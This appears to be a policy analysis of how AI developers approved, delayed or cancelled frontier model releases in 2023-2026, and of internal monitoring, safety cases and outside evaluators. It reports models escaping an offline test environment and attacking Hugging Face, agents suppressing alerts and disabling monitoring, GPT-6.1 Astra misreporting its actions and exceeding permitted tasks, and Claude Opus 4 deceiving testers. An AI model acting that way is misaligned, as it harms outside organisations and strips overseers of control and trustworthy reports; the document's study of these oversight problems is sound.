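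This reply is partly convincing. In 2023 testers were still working out what to look for in a model like GPT-4, and once they know, they can automate much of the search. Comparing months with days therefore exaggerates the loss. But automated tests are best at finding dangers that somebody has already thought of. If a new model has a new kind of dangerous ability, people need time to experiment with it, and a fixed launch date takes that time away.

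The best outside support for the report comes from METR, which received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. OpenAI disclosed the arrangement in its system card, so nobody disputes it. However, METR's access doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had with the model, and it doesn't by itself show that a deadline caused METR's short window.

### Warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

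In the most serious recent case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They did so months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a September 2026 New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

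Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any concern seriously. Pusateri said it had internal channels for reporting problems, had slowed some AI development, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times article includes no specific denial of the exchange.

The reporters saw the employees' messages, which are better evidence than a recollection, but their account of the executives' answer may rest on what the two workers told them. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses. The reporters' account is compatible with the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model, because executives who underestimate a model will see little reason to delay its tests.

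Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but the exchange shows that a release date can make tests more dangerous as well as less informative. The harm in this case came before the public had the model, whereas most discussion of rushed testing assumes that nothing bad can happen until then.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In October 2026, after leaving, he wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson was criticizing the company's general pace rather than any one approval.

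### Investors, partners and customers

A developer's sponsors are the outsiders whose money it depends on or hopes to get. They include investors, cloud companies, large customers and people who might buy its shares. Most of them gain from an early launch, so they have a motive to press for one. Showing that they influenced a release would require more evidence, such as a request from a sponsor, a contract with a delivery date, or a decision-maker's statement that a sponsor's wishes were a reason for the decision.

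Microsoft is the only investor for which there is good evidence. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and, as the India test showed, could give users access to OpenAI's models without waiting for approval, so it did not need to press anyone for it. Microsoft also decided to launch Bing. There is no public evidence in either case that it pushed OpenAI to approve a model that OpenAI wanted to hold back. The Bing launch also shows how a partnership can weaken a review, since Microsoft's ethics experts were judging a product without knowing what data OpenAI had used to build it.

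Google's management used the promise of a new product to reassure investors on its earnings call. That doesn't show that investors had asked for Bard or knew about the reviewers' objections. After Bard made its public mistake, investors sold Google's shares. Shareholders can therefore push a company towards caution as well as speed, although they tend to notice an embarrassing demonstration much sooner than a hidden risk.

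There is less evidence about large customers. A month after Bard's release, Bloomberg cited, as a recent development, reports that Samsung might replace Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices. That would have been a strong commercial reason for Google to hurry, but Bloomberg cited the reports after the launch, so the reports can't establish why Google launched when it did. The remark about demand for o3 described the market in general and named no customer.

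Share offerings became a more pressing issue in 2026, when several developers considered or completed them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reported that OpenAI had ruled out a listing that year and that Altman cited safety work as the reason, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. He later told journalists that Wall Street's short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

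Altman, who gives final approval at OpenAI, admitted that shareholders could influence release decisions. His comment is also a flattering explanation for postponing a listing, and OpenAI may have had further reasons to wait, as its models had recently attacked other organisations. He was talking about pressure that OpenAI might face in future, but the company already has private investors, who also want a return.

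Anthropic went public in November 2026. The day before trading was due to start, Sam Altman said he didn't know whether its approach to AI was safe and criticised the industry's "race dynamic" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He was speaking as a direct competitor, and he offered no evidence that the listing had affected a launch.

Soon afterwards, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources about models that the two companies had not yet released. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profits before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs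 us". In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, wrote that release decisions now rested with "CEOs with enormous financial conflicts of interest". He is right about the conflict, which gives the CEOs a motive to put profits first. However, the employees were describing what they feared might happen, and none of these reports identifies a model that Anthropic or OpenAI released because of its investors.

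### Are deadlines the problem?

Like other companies that sell products, AI developers set deadlines, but they also have particular reasons to do so. No test can prove that a model is safe, so testers could always ask for another week. With a fixed date, they have to decide which tests matter most. Delays also keep the model from users who would benefit from it. A well-prepared team may learn as much in a week as a disorganised one learns in a month.

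Defenders of the companies can also point out that there is no public evidence that the launch of GPT-4o, Bard or Bing led to mass casualties or damage on the scale that safety frameworks cover. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's haste with GPT-4o meant either that the company was reckless or that its managers thought fears about current models were exaggerated. On the second view, they were right not to delay a useful product for elaborate tests of unlikely catastrophes.

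That defence is fairly strong for the models of 2023 and 2024, but we can infer little from it about the quality of the reviews. If GPT-4o was incapable of causing a catastrophe, it would have been just as harmless after six months of tests or after none. The quality of a review matters when a model is dangerous, and by September 2026 OpenAI had designated one of its models Critical for cybersecurity. As models become more capable, a rushed test is more likely to approve a dangerous one, even if the test itself stays the same.

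Some of these releases still went wrong. Bing's chatbot behaved badly enough to embarrass Microsoft, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused problems that OpenAI's launch tests did not cover. Such failures matter to users even though they fall far below a framework's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra just before a company event, so a scheduled event does not always force a release. But nobody outside the company can tell how often reviewers ask for a delay and are refused. Developers could remove much of the pressure by counting the testing period from the day the final version is ready. If training then ran three weeks late, the launch would move by three weeks without reviewers having to request it. A company that couldn't move its event could present an older model that had already passed, as OpenAI was prepared to do with GPT-4o.

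### The cases ranked by evidence

The ranking below is based on how well the public evidence supports the claim that launch pressure affected a review, not on how much harm followed.

| | Case | Reported effect of the pressure | Strength of the evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week | Strong: a member of the Preparedness team confirmed the week and the "squeezed" timing | It cut no corners and would allow more time in future |
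| 2 | Bard, March 2023 | A manager removed a recommendation against release | Fairly strong: two unnamed people described the change, and the manager agrees that she edited the assessment | Reviewers had no say on experiments, and she added risks to the list |
| 3 | Monitoring of tests at OpenAI, 2026 | Executives put the schedule ahead of employees' requests for better monitoring | Moderate: reporters saw the employees' emails, but the executives' answer is less well documented | It takes concerns seriously and has slowed some development |
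| 4 | OpenAI's testing time, 2025 | Tests that had taken months took days | Moderate: eight unnamed people, with some support from METR's one week with GPT-4.5 | Automation made testing more efficient |
| 5 | Bing, February 2023 | Microsoft launched despite its ethics staff's concerns | Weak on the cause: documents record the concerns, but nothing shows that the event date shortened the review | Experts from across the company worked on Bing, and the first release was limited |
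| 6 | Employees' fears at Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Leaders might put profits before safety | Weak: many sources, but no particular release | OpenAI's new rules could slow releases; Anthropic may hold back at a cost to itself |

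## Models held back, and reviews that now begin before release

In 2026 several developers held back models that they could have sold. Anthropic limited one release to selected organisations, OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another, and Meta said it had delayed one. These are the best public examples of companies withholding approval from their own models. How much they prove depends on whether the companies were following rules written in advance or their managers decided at the time.

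### Claude Mythos Preview: access for a chosen group

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a chosen group of organisations. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic's remaining duty to delay probably did not require this limit, because a model's hacking skill does not trigger that duty on its own. The limit therefore seems to have depended on the judgement of Anthropic's managers.

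A company can accept a limited release more easily than no release, because it still gets some customers and learns how the model behaves in real use. But everyone else has to wait. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan*, published the same month, argued against both unrestricted release and confining such abilities to "a small number of selected organizations", on the grounds that a country's security depends on many different defenders. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for these customers, but its argument is fair. A small software project outside the chosen group has the same flaws as before and no new way to find them. The main question is whether wider access would help such defenders more than it helps attackers, which depends partly on how well a developer can tell them apart.

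### GPT-6 Astra: released after a delay

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

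Because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, a company that waits for proof of danger may wait too long. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extending monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said staff would have to pause their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

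OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began to roll it out on 3 September. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and now believed its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. When it designated Astra, OpenAI linked to its announcement of the April 2025 edition.

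The 2025 edition did not specify which safeguards a Critical model needed, so OpenAI had to choose them, build them and judge them sufficient in less than a month, while holding back a valuable model. A standard written beforehand would have been harder to tailor to the model. But one written in April 2025 could not have reflected the lessons of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI says it took into account.

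OpenAI published some of its evidence. In its tests of jailbreaks seeking harmful cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and later investigations of abuse, have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did.

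Based on its own tests in artificial conditions, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as its developers intend. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI also restricted what most customers could do with the model. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to add other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards for everyone else might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could earn money from Astra while withholding the abilities that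 worried it most from most customers. It depends on safeguards more than Anthropic's arrangement did, because far more people can try to get around them.

The published threshold is probably the main reason OpenAI kept to the delay. Once it had announced that Astra might be Critical, it could not release the model without either defending its safeguards or openly breaking its rules. But the rules did not specify how long the delay should last or how strong the safeguards should be. *Path to Astra* does not name the person who approved the release or report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

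### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled before a developer event

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its annual developer conference was due the next day, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes the new model as more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

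The same model had improved in another way, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was hard to balance the two. A model that has learned to push past obstacles may also push past a user's limits. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, so a later version may still be released to the public.

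OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its capabilities but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior. The cancellation fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch even if other results were good. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the bar that Jain mentioned, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of it or whether OpenAI's earlier models would have passed.

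OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling than it might have. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before, so it already had a strong model to sell. And on 25 September it had disclosed that a different model, supposed to be offline during training, had reached a public chatbot. It would have been awkward, a few weeks later, to launch a model known to overstep its limits. Safety and the company's reputation both favoured cancelling, so we can infer little from the decision about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

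Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but objected to how OpenAI reached it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make these choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

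Meta's case has the least public evidence. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and a company delaying its own model would support that view. Unless Meta publishes its test results, outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers stopped a finished model or the model wasn't ready.

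### Why approval at release can come too late

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's account. Even a perfect release review would not have prevented the attack, because this model would never have undergone one.

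OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. The company's customers were therefore better protected from its models than outsiders were during its experiments. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on staff use and the most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

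Some of this gap comes from testing itself, because testers use a version that almost never refuses them and is more dangerous than anything customers will see. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not fully address this danger. It required safeguards against severe harm before deployment for a High model, but required them during development only for a Critical one. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable released model that July, was rated High.

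OpenAI now gives several reasons for controlling research more tightly than public use. Models in research may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on an unusually large scale, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models also take a huge number of actions that nobody checks individually.

The next danger comes when employees start to use the model for their own work, because it may then have access to the company's code and messages, whereas a model in a test may have nothing valuable to damage. Yet staff use can also reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which employees saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused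 access and used the failures to design new tests. Banning internal use would deprive a company of this information, but allowing it too early exposes the company's live systems to a model whose failures are still poorly understood.

Anthropic later reported similar problems, saying that some of its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

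### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and the testing that led to it. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

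The state wants a judge to declare this conduct a public nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In its complaint, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and OpenAI can still contest them in court.

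Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta's office disputed the last claim, saying OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

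OpenAI has conceded some of the facts, including the gaps in its monitoring. The allegation that it knew the danger and went ahead anyway is harder to prove. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company underestimated the model, which would make the failure a mistake rather than a deliberate risk. The employees' reported warnings about poor monitoring would count against that explanation. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a description of each incident, because "loss of control" could cover both a harmless breach of a test's rules and an attack on another company.

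The state is suing both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose Safety and Security Committee can halt releases. Bonta's office and OpenAI had agreed on the committee's powers about a year earlier. The lawsuit mainly concerns training and testing, which happen long before a release decision. If the state wins, a court could impose requirements on work that a release review would not cover.

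### OpenAI's reviews before release

Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI published a description of how it manages risk from training to public use. The procedure has three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections | Checks before the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in isolation, without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Safety documentation, which OpenAI wants to require before a frontier training run continues |
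| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work, and it can reach the internet, workplace messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour |
| External deployment | OpenAI makes it available to people and organisations more broadly | Alignment, automated filters and investigations of misuse | More alignment and safety tests, a system card, and outside testing for the most capable models |

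Each review covers both the model and the protections around it, so OpenAI could decide that a model is safe enough to study but not to use. For example, a model that sometimes ignores instructions may do little harm in isolation but could do a lot of harm with access to the company's source code. Before giving employees such a model, OpenAI replays records of past programming work to see how the model would have behaved. When it prepares the model for release, it also reviews the alerts raised while employees used it.

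OpenAI also made it easier to stop a model during research. It can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, whether or not the researcher's own software has a way to stop it. The incident of 20 September shows why this was needed. Monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had got online, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. Under a procedure OpenAI described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the procedure applied here, staff took far longer than it allowed.

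OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. Now, if monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. This is better than asking researchers to interrupt an expensive run, because they have a reason to hope the alert is wrong.

The company has also started to use safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, the developer might claim that the model cannot reach the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment, and the results could serve as evidence for that claim. The developer might then claim that monitors would catch an escape in time, which needs separate evidence. A reviewer can challenge each step, which is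 harder to do when a report gives only the conclusion that the overall risk is low.

OpenAI acknowledges that it would be difficult to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow. This is especially difficult during training. Engineers can inspect an aircraft before it flies, but someone approving the next part of a training run has to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. Reviewers therefore need to revisit the arguments as training continues, because the model keeps changing.

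It is unclear who has to approve a move between stages. OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. This wording does not require anyone to consult the group about a particular model. If a research team and its managers can approve internal deployment themselves, the new reviews could be less independent than the old one at release, where the group at least sends a recommendation to the chief executive. The group has a firmer role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish it, and the group decides if people disagree.

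OpenAI also relies heavily on monitoring while employees use a model. But the Associated Press noted that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents already in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI has invited four outside assessors to examine models in training and internal use, although thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Sam Altman promised.

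### How Anthropic's rules differ

Anthropic's policy is clearer about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans as well as deployment plans, so their authority begins before a release. But they base their decisions on a periodic Risk Report, whereas OpenAI's reviews happen when a particular model is about to gain new access.

The difference matters most for a model that appears between two of Anthropic's reports. If employees use a much more capable model for months before its launch, the analysis required at launch could come after much of the danger. Anthropic may well examine such a model privately first, but requiring a review before staff use would be more reliable than tying the review to the calendar or a launch. OpenAI could copy Anthropic by naming the people who must approve each move. The two rules are compatible, and neither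 would require an outside regulator.

### Whether self-approval worked

There is a good case that self-approval worked in these examples. OpenAI's own tests found the problems with both Astra models before the public had access, and the company told the public about its doubts over GPT-6 Astra within a day. Its August changes caused what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later cancelled a model's release, about as much as an outside reviewer could have asked for, over behaviour that a company more interested in sales might have dismissed as a minor flaw.

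The argument against OpenAI is that it became this strict after its models had attacked another company. According to the New York Times, employees had asked for better monitoring months earlier, and executives had responded by pointing to the release schedule. After the attack, OpenAI stopped work until it had added monitoring. The company told reporters that its new rules were part of a wider tightening and not just a response to the incident. That may be true, since Astra's abilities would have raised the same questions anyway. But if the Times report is accurate, employees' warnings had not been enough to change OpenAI's priorities.

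Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview before the Hugging Face incident, so developers sometimes restrict a model without a public failure of that kind. This decision is weaker evidence that a company would refuse to release a model at all, because Anthropic still gave customers access.

These examples don't show how often companies approve models they should have stopped. A company has good reason to publicise a responsible refusal, but a mistaken approval looks like any other launch until something goes wrong. Companies can also easily reverse these decisions. OpenAI chose when to restart its largest training run, and it can change the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

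OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). These requirements would also bind its competitors, so the company has commercial reasons to want them. In the meantime, before testing its next model, it could publish the standard the model must meet. If the model then failed, OpenAI could still release it, but everyone would know the company had changed its mind.

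## Outside testers who cannot stop a release

Before a major release, AI developers often ask outsiders to test the model. These testers may find problems that the developer's staff missed, but the developer chooses them, decides how long they have to test, and can release the model regardless of what they find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists support for its safety claims and protection against blind spots among the company's aims for such tests.

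### How a test before release works

Governments run two of the main testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both. In May 2026, CAISI also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements give CAISI's experts access to models but no authority over their release.

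Developers also invite private evaluators. METR mostly measures what models can do by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the new model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming.

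Testers need enough time with a version close to the one customers will get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Testers can recheck their early findings on the launch candidates, but only if they get them in time. METR had just one week with GPT-4.5.

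Testers can also do less in a week than they used to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Testing an agent that works on a task for hours requires a realistic environment, tools and some way to check what the agent did, all of which take time to build.

Some reviewers see internal documents too. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it could read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read those models'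 raw reasoning. METR did not tie this exercise to any launch, so it could examine models that the public might never get. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

There is no common rule about payment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no money from OpenAI for its current work there, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR, also a nonprofit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A tester with its own money can risk annoying a developer, though it still depends on the developer for access. Experiments in other industries suggest that auditors are stricter when the company they inspect neither picks nor pays them.

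Once the tests are over, the developer has few obligations. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says outside results inform its review of a model and it reports them in system cards "where possible and relevant". It could keep that promise without fixing a problem or explaining why it hasn't. Testers have more influence if they can publish their own findings. METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so the public had an outside view from the start.

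### What outside findings have changed

Outside testers' findings have clearly changed a launch in only a few public cases. In the best-known case, in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, said it had since fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version. Anthropic might have made the same fix without Apollo, since its own tests had also found deception.

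METR's review of OpenAI's open-weight models improved the pre-launch tests, because OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that joint work with the two government institutes led to stronger safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user, but only after customers had started using it. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out its attacks on the released version. The flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI then fixed the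 flaws.

Outside reviewers can also correct a company's written argument that a model is safe. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic had already sent METR a revised report, and METR expected the public version to change in the same way. In a May review, METR (2026) expected similar changes to Anthropic's analysis of automated AI research. Both reviews improved Anthropic's case for releasing the model, which it had already done in February.

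The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found it more prone than its predecessor to unauthorised attacks in simulations. But the institute published its report on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout. OpenAI may have seen the results before launch, when they could do the most good. Until the report came out, customers and outside experts could not compare the results with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its most aligned model.

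### What Anthropic has put in place

A short test of a nearly finished model can't show much about how it was trained or how the developer's staff use it. Embedded assessors are supposed to fill this gap. They are outside evaluators who work within a developer for weeks or months and see some of its internal material.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Both companies later signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also calls for outside evaluators.

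Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

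Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

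METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do a narrow investigation and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Whether an "independent evaluator" can criticise Anthropic publicly without its consent therefore depends on the tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

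A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, using internal data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

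Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

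METR still disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without an outside reviewer, the public would probably not have heard that view.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

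OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it examines | Scope | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
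| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, within which METR sets its own priorities | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its specialists work alongside OpenAI's researchers | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own use |

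METR had wanted to do more, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment that would examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they have not agreed on its scope. METR has relevant experience, since one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had recently spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

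Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent review, as thezvi notes, because its findings are mainly for the researchers it works with. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns less from it about whether they are safe.

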